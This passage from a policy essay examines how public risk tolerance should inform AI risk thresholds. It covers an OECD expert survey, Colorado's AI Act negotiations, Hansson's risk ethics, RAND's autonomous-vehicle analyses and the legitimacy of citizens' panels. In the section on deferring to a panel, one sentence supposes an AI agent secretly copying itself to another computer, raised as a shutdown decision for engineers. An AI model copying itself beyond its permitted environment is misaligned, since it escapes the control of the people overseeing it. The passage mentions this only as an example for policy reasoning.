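The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, asked experts in 2024 how such limits should be set. They invited 379 people from government, business, universities and civil society, and 166 took part. Schuett and colleagues report average agreement on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree):

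| Statement | Average agreement |
|---|---|
| **Risk thresholds should be based on** | |
| Expert opinion | 0.63 |
| Thresholds from other safety-critical industries | 0.61 |
| Cost-benefit analysis | 0.59 |
| Risks people accept in everyday activities | −0.02 |
| **These groups should provide input** | |
| Academic and research institutions | 1.43 |
| Civil society organisations | 1.28 |
| Intergovernmental organisations | 1.19 |
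| AI companies | 1.12 |
| The people most affected by the risks | 1.04 |
| The public | 0.66 |

Public preferences ranked last among the four possible bases for a risk threshold, but their average score of −0.02 is neutral, so the experts did not reject the idea outright. The statement about public preferences was not among the five that divided the experts most, which suggests that many were unsure or indifferent rather than firmly on opposite sides.

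The statement concerned revealed preferences, such as the risk people seem to accept when they drive. Someone could doubt that we can learn anything about AI from driving and still want a regulator to run a survey or a citizens' assembly. The result is therefore weak evidence about how experts view methods of asking people directly.

The experts may also have endorsed revealed preferences without intending to. They favoured thresholds from other industries, but HSE based its limit for workers on the risks that workers already accepted. They also favoured cost-benefit analysis, which usually relies on a value of statistical life that economists estimate from wages. Both approaches bring people's past choices into the threshold but make them harder to see and question.

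The experts gave slightly more support to input from AI companies than to input from the people most affected by the risks, although one of their strongest shared concerns was that conflicts of interest could influence thresholds (1.54). Letting companies decide alone had the least support of all 98 statements (−1.43), while panels that include governments, companies, civil society and affected people scored 1.08. Some experts cautioned that members of the public often lack the technical knowledge to contribute much.

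The OECD ran a public consultation alongside the survey, and 45 people took part. It promoted the consultation by email and on LinkedIn, and most participants had to log in to a website to comment. In the first of six questions, the OECD asked which publications on AI risk thresholds participants had found useful, and they recommended 79 resources, including 37 academic papers. Other questions covered thresholds based on computing power and requirements for systems that exceed a threshold. These questions suit people who already follow the debate, and at least three participants had also answered the expert survey.

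Twenty-five participants in the consultation pointed out that the computing power used to train a model is an imperfect guide to its risk, and eight wanted public consultation to help set thresholds. But none of the questions was about how much risk people would tolerate, so a government could not use the answers to measure public risk tolerance.

### A private working group in Colorado

The Colorado AI Act of 2024 regulates oversight arrangements and sets no numerical failure rate. It was due to take effect in February 2026, but technology companies objected to its cost and its effect on innovation. Governor Jared Polis called a special session in August 2025, and the legislature delayed the law until the end of June 2026.

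A working group began to negotiate a revision in October 2025. Its members came from organisations that represent consumers, hospitals, school districts, technology users and companies, according to Government Technology's *Colorado AI Group Reveals Its Approved Policy Guidelines*. In March 2026 they unanimously approved a proposal that would require companies and public bodies to tell people in advance when AI contributes to an important decision about them. After an unfavourable decision, the company or public body would have 30 days to explain it and tell the person how to correct wrong data.

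The proposal made the right to a human review less certain. The 2024 act offered an appeal to a human where technically feasible. Under the proposal, people would learn how to request a review "if available", and companies would have to provide one only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so they could refuse a review that was technically easy but expensive. Job seekers in the hiring experiment by Wang and colleagues valued an appeal at every error rate tested, so evidence from the public would have been useful in deciding on this change.

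No legislators took part in the group. State representative Brianna Titone, who had sponsored the original act, said in StateScoop's *Colorado releases new AI Policy framework aimed revising the state’s 2024 law* that this was deliberate, "because of open meeting laws". Their presence would presumably have required the group to meet in public. Private meetings can make it easier for opponents to compromise, but they also prevent outsiders from seeing what each side gave up. The vote was unanimous, but Titone understood that many members who voted yes had reservations.

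Stanford's National Deliberation on AI Policies took place at about the time the group started work, so its findings could have informed the negotiations. But the group had no formal duty to consider them, and neither news account of the group's proposal mentions the poll. Consumer representatives took part in the negotiations and may have known their members' concerns well, but no random sample of Coloradans advised the group.

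The remaining route was the legislature, which later narrowed the act. Its committees hear public testimony on bills, so a rejected job applicant could have objected to the weaker right of review. But by then the governor had endorsed a unanimous compromise, and changing one part of it risked reopening the rest.

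## When public risk tolerance should set a threshold

Colorado's working group weakened the right to a human review without consulting a random sample of the people who might need one. Whether it should have consulted them depends on what entitles people to a say in the risks they face and on whether they would use that say well.

### What exposure entitles people to

Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, starts from a right not to be put at risk by other people, which only good reasons can override. Risk analysts more often add up the probable harms and benefits, no matter whom they affect. Hansson tests their method with a hypothetical gas leak at a chemical factory. The manager can send in the only competent repairman, who would have a 90% chance of dying, or release the gas, which would give each of 10,000 neighbours a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. Sending the repairman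 would result in 0.9 expected deaths, and releasing the gas would result in ten. Hansson argues that a rational manager could still refuse to send him, because it would be unfair to expose one person to so much danger.

The right not to be exposed to risk cannot amount to a veto. If everyone exposed to a risk had to consent, neighbours could forbid one another to drive or to heat their houses with coal. Hansson's solution is to let people exchange risks. Drivers endanger one another, but all gain from being allowed to drive. Someone who breathes one factory's fumes may use the products of another factory that pollutes someone else's air. Hansson would therefore allow a risk if it belongs to a social system of risk-taking that benefits the exposed person and shares its advantages fairly. Without the fairness condition, a lower class could do all the dangerous work in return for a life barely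 better than having no society at all.

A cyclist who never takes a driverless taxi could still benefit from the taxis if they hit fewer cyclists than human drivers do. It is harder to see how a qualified applicant benefits from hiring software that wrongly rejects them, especially if there is no appeal. But Hansson's rule, which is explicitly preliminary, doesn't set a numerical limit. It also doesn't imply that the people exposed to a risk should choose the limit, since a court or regulator could protect them without a survey. The rule does require officials to find out what those people value, because officials can't otherwise tell whether an arrangement benefits them.

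### Value judgements and lasting rules

Engineers can estimate how many people a fleet of self-driving taxis will kill, but no measurement can show whether cheaper taxis are worth that many deaths. Liu and colleagues call this choice "a political matter". *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* treats the definition of acceptable risk as unresolved for the most advanced AI, and says affected members of the public should help define it. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticizes AI technologists for setting risk tolerances in place of democratic deliberation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) also argues against letting industry set the thresholds, and cites a survey by Uuk and colleagues in which 51–78% of experts wanted third parties to set them.

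But the third party could be a government department, and an elected minister can also claim to speak for the public. The argument from values shows that experts have no special authority over what is acceptable, but it doesn't show that survey respondents have that authority instead.

A more practical argument is that rules may not last if the public never accepted them. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, discusses an example from Philip Pettit. A policy of light sentences works well until an offender who avoided prison commits a horrific crime, and a politician campaigns for harsher punishment. Pettit would give oversight of sentencing to a commission that includes a representative sample of the public. Lafont objects that everyone outside the commission would remain just as open to the politician's campaign. Similarly, a threshold for driverless taxis might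 not survive the first death of a child if only a small panel had heard why the threshold allowed any deaths.

However, predictions of a backlash can be wrong. Waymo's ridership in California reached a new peak three months after one of its cars struck a child. A rule can also last for decades because it suits the majority, even though it treats a minority badly.

### Mistakes, doubts and prejudices

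People are bad at judging small probabilities. Changing a survey's format can change the median estimate of extinction risk by a factor of 750,000, so these estimates can't be used to choose between a threshold of one in a million and one in ten million. The best approach is to ask people questions they can answer, such as whether they would give up the right to appeal in exchange for fewer errors, or whether a death rate should be lower for machines than for humans, and have statisticians turn the answers into rates.

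People who reject a tiny official figure may also have a point. Hansson observes that for a non-expert, much of the risk may lie in the chance that the experts are wrong. Suppose that engineers put the yearly chance of a disaster at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that they have overlooked something and the real figure is one in 10,000. Their possible mistake then contributes

(1/1,000) × (1/10,000) = 1/10,000,000

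which is 100 times the official estimate.

Demands for safety may also rest on bias. Shariff and colleagues found that reducing people's tendency to overrate their own driving barely changed how safe they required a self-driving car to be. Regulators could test other mistaken beliefs the same way and, if correcting one changes the demand, rely on the corrected answer. A demand that doesn't change could still rest on some other mistake, but officials would need evidence of one before dismissing it.

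Prejudice calls for a different response, because correcting the facts may not remove it. In Bansak and Paulson's experiment, participants gave little weight to whether white people and minorities faced wrongful decisions at equal rates. A threshold based on their choices could permit a system that wrongly jails minorities far more often than white people. No level of public support would justify that, so a requirement of equal treatment has to limit what the public can decide.

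### Lives lost by waiting

Kalra and Groves, at the research organisation RAND, studied the possible harm from strict safety demands by comparing two policies: allowing Americans to buy self-driving cars that are 10% safer than the average human driver, or waiting until the cars are 75% or 90% safer. Liu's respondents wanted cars four to five times as safe, which means 75–80% fewer deaths and is close to the 75% standard.

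RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of the 500 scenarios. In one, autonomous cars that are 10% safer go on sale in 2020, become about 90% safer by 2035, account for 80% of driving after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators insist on nearly perfect cars, which reach buyers only in 2040. Drivers then adopt the cars faster, but the cars save 580,000 lives by 2070. In RAND's *The Enemy of Good*, waiting did not reduce long-term deaths under any conditions the researchers explored.

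This result depends on assumptions about how quickly people buy the cars, how much they drive, and how much safer human-driven cars become. It also assumes that early crashes don't turn the public against the technology. Kalra acknowledged that a major backlash could halt the industry and cause the greatest loss of life. She thought the right standard was probably between slightly better than average and nearly perfect.

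The most important assumption is that the cars improve quickly by driving more. About 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. At that death toll, replacing every car at once with one that was 10% safer and never improved would save 3,700 lives a year, or 185,000 over 50 years. So more than four-fifths of the 1.1 million lives saved in RAND's example come from later improvement.

Waymo's record suggests that this improvement does not require mass sales. Its published rate of injury crashes is 82% below its human benchmark, and its cars have driven 271 million miles without a driver, less than Americans drive in an hour. Waymo did need public roads to learn on, however. A regulator could therefore set a strict standard for mass deployment without losing most of the benefit, as long as it allowed closely supervised trial fleets.

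A 10% standard would also be very hard to enforce. Human drivers have about one fatal crash per 100 million miles. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) calculates that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it is at least as safe. Showing a 10% improvement would take roughly 25 billion miles, about 90 times Waymo's recorded mileage. The surgeon Jonathan Slotkin compared Waymo's results after about 100 million miles to a medical trial that researchers stop early because the treatment works. CleanTechnica's *Why Autonomous Vehicles Need Billions of Miles* (2025) disputes the comparison on statistical grounds.

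Even a real 10% improvement in safety might not come from the automated driver. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) imagine a fleet whose whole advantage comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. In their example, the same cars would be even safer with a human driver. Selling human-driven cars with automatic emergency braking would then save more lives than automation, and the public would be right to reject the claim that delaying automation kills people.

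### How many people must accept the risk

A regulator that decides to use a survey despite these arguments still has to choose what share of people must accept the risk. The table shows how many deaths from self-driving cars Liu's acceptance curves would permit.

| Share who must accept the risk | South Korea, deaths per 10 million people per year | China, deaths per 10 million people per year |
|---|---|---|
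| 50% | 22 | 5.0 |
| 60% | 7.9 | 1.2 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 0.30 |
| 80% | 1.0 | 0.08 |

In South Korea, acceptance falls by about 22.1 percentage points for each tenfold rise in risk, so requiring 80% acceptance instead of 50% makes the limit about 23 times stricter (10^(30/22.1)). In China, where acceptance falls by only 16.6 points, the limit becomes more than 60 times stricter. For a country of 50 million people, the limit based on the Korean answers would be 110 deaths a year under the 50% rule and five under the 80% rule. The lowest Chinese figures are also extrapolations, because the lowest risk in the questionnaire was one death per 10 million people.

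Requiring 50% of the public to accept a risk treats the threshold like an ordinary law, while requiring 80% protects people who would otherwise be outvoted. But the higher share also favors existing technology if only new technology needs such broad consent. By the 80% rule, South Korea could tolerate 8.6 deaths per 10 million people a year from human drivers, about a hundredth of the actual number. A fifth of the public could therefore keep the more dangerous technology in use by rejecting its replacement. The choice of share is political, and officials should make it before they see how public acceptance varies with risk, so that nobody can pick the share that gives the limit they wanted.

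### Whose tolerance counts

Majority acceptance can also hide opposition from the people harmed by a system's errors. Suppose wheelchair users make up 10% of a town and a driverless taxi often fails to recognise them. If 60% of other residents accept the taxi but only 5% of wheelchair users do, overall acceptance is 54.5%, and the taxi meets a majority threshold.

Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, finds such cases by sorting people according to whether they bear the risk, receive the benefits or make the decision, and then looking for troubling combinations of these roles. In a taxi service, the company makes the decisions and profits, passengers bear some risk in return for a ride, and pedestrians may bear risk without benefiting or having a say. A survey of customers would leave out these pedestrians, who have the best reason to complain.

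One safeguard is a separate risk limit for each group of road users. Koopman and Widen cite a European Commission report which recommends that no category of road user should face more harm, even if total harm falls. They also quote the researcher Noah Goodall, who doubts that people would accept a car that killed 1,000 fewer occupants but 100 more pedestrians. But banning such a car would mean 900 more deaths overall, and early fleets drive too few miles for anyone to measure the risk to small groups. It may be better to treat any increase in a group's risk as a defect that the company must fix by a deadline or face suspension.

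Countries can set different risk limits for driverless taxis because most of the harm stays local. They can't do so for an AI system that could help someone start a pandemic, since the country with the loosest limit would expose the others to the risk it accepted. A national survey can inform a country's position in international negotiations, but it doesn't show that people abroad consent to the risk.

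Nobody can survey future people. They may benefit from safer technology, as in RAND's scenarios, or lose everything in a catastrophe. Koopman and Widen point out that deploying immature cars to make later ones safer transfers risk from future road users to present ones. With catastrophic AI risk, people today could enjoy the benefits while future people bear the risk. An assembly could appoint members to argue for future generations, but they would have to guess what those generations would tolerate.

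Averages are also a poor guide to catastrophic risk. Hansson notes that minimising expected deaths works well for road safety because chance evens out over thousands of accidents. A nuclear war would be too large for any number of other decisions to balance out. The same reasoning applies to human extinction from AI, so setting a threshold for it requires judging how much caution a single irreversible event deserves.

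### Deferring to a panel

Deliberation could improve all these judgements, but it creates a problem of authority. Lafont objects to giving real decision-making power to mini-publics, her term for small groups of randomly chosen citizens, including deliberative polls and citizens' assemblies. Supporters say that such a group mirrors the population and filters out ill-informed opinion. Lafont argues that the filtering makes the group less representative. A random sample resembles the public at first, but deliberation is meant to change its members' views, and afterwards they may hold views that most citizens reject.

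Supporters could answer that everyone else would have changed their minds too, but members of a panel seldom all agree, so an outsider can't know which side they would have joined. Suppose that 60% of a panel accept an AI system's error rate and 40% reject it after hearing the same evidence. A citizen who opposes the system has no reason to identify with the 60%. The citizen could read the panel's materials to find out which side is right, but would then be relying on their own judgement instead of the panel's. Lafont adds that if the panel's authority comes from its better reasoning, a committee of experts might have an even stronger claim to it.

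One reply is that the public need not defer blindly, because a panel can publish its reasons and outsiders can check whether the members considered their concerns. Governments also have to act on some evidence, and an ordinary poll leaves out just as many people as a deliberative one. Citizens already live with decisions by juries and regulators that they would not have made. These replies justify giving a panel's views considerable weight, but not letting it bind the public. The comparison with juries does not support binding authority, because jurors apply laws that elected legislators can change.

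Lafont would accept panels that challenge public opinion or official policy. A minority that wanted a stricter AI threshold could reopen the debate by pointing to a representative group that came to agree after studying the issue. People outside the panels seem to want a similar limit on the panels' power. *Just Advisory and Maximally Representative* (Goldberg, 2021) used a conjoint experiment to study what makes such forums legitimate to people who did not take part. As its title indicates, they favored forums that only advise and are as representative as possible.

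Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, argues that assemblies would be good at stating what a society values and how much risk it will bear, but bad at diagnosing a technical incident, which calls for speed, specialist knowledge and sometimes secrecy. In an emergency, officials would act within limits that an assembly had helped set in advance. An assembly could later review whether the officials had acted legitimately.

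This is a sensible division, but diagnosis also involves values, because how much evidence we need depends on what happens if we are wrong. Hansson gives the example of someone who checks a revolver and confidently says it is empty, but objects when another person points it at their head and asks to pull the trigger. Engineers face the same issue when they suspect that an AI agent may have copied itself to another computer and must decide whether to shut it down. An assembly couldn't interpret the logs for them, but it could decide beforehand whether a 10% chance that the agent has copied itself is enough to justify a shutdown.

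### Five uses for public evidence

Public evidence can do more, or less, than fix a number. Five uses seem plausible, and they need different methods:

| Use | Evidence that fits | Condition that matters most |
|---|---|---|
| Fix the failure rate | Direct survey and deliberative poll that ask the same question | Officials choose the required share in advance |
| Set bounds within which experts choose | Deliberative poll or assembly that considers both acceptable and tolerable risk | Experts explain the figure they choose |
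| Rank harms | Focus groups to collect them, then a conjoint survey | People who bear the harms help to write the list |
| Choose oversight rights | Conjoint survey and citizens' jury | Respondents can reject every option |
| Test a proposed rule | Deliberative poll on a draft, then a study of behaviour during a trial | The draft can still change |

Fixing the rate requires the strongest evidence. It makes sense only for frequent harms that people can picture, such as wrong payments by an AI agent, and only if different question wordings and samples give similar answers. Setting bounds is more realistic. When different wordings produce different limits, experts could choose a figure between them based on cost and the failure rate a fleet can demonstrate. For catastrophic risks, even bounds may require too much precision, but a panel could still say which disasters deserve the strictest safeguards.

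The case for public influence is strongest for oversight rights. People know what it is like to receive an unexplained rejection, and the job applicants in Wang's study valued an appeal at every error rate tested. A right of appeal also helps the minority who would have chosen a different error rate. Conjoint surveys can show which rights matter most to people, and a jury can work out what an appeal should involve. Observing how people behave is a useful check, because a right to approve an agent's actions does little for users who approve everything.

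Testing a draft rule avoids many problems of interpretation, because people react to a specific proposal and its drawbacks. The British government could have done this for driverless taxis by showing participants in its workshops a draft with a crash rate, a system of inspections and an estimate of how much delay a stricter standard would cause.

For any of these uses, the regulator should publish the questions, briefing materials and analysis plan before the study begins. An organisation that gains from a loose or strict limit can help to pay for the study, but should not choose the questions. Studies should at least disclose such interests. RAND, for example, notes that Kalra's spouse co-founded an autonomous vehicle company, and says that this had no influence on the report. The regulator should also name the decision that the results will inform and the date by which it will decide. Stanford's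 poll on the Colorado act was not linked in this way to the work of revising the law.

Officials may have good reasons to depart from the results, but they should state those reasons. Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up?*, point out that earlier research had overlooked how ignoring a mini-public's recommendations might damage legitimacy. Companies that set their own limits should also have to respond to the results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scores the process by which companies define a risk tolerance, giving half of the marks for justifying departures from other industries' norms and half for consulting the public or seeking guidance from regulators. A company could therefore score full marks for this process without consulting the public.

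Finally, the regulator should repeat the study on a fixed schedule and after major changes in the technology, keeping some questions identical so that a change in wording isn't mistaken for a change in opinion. It should not tighten the threshold solely because of a survey taken the week after a fatal crash, or loosen it automatically as tolerance grows. Participants in the British workshops expected to demand less proof once driverless vehicles were familiar, which would be reasonable if the vehicles had proved safe by then. But a regulator should not relax a threshold because people have become less attentive. The testers who approved dangerous commands more often as a session went on had not learned that the commands were safe.
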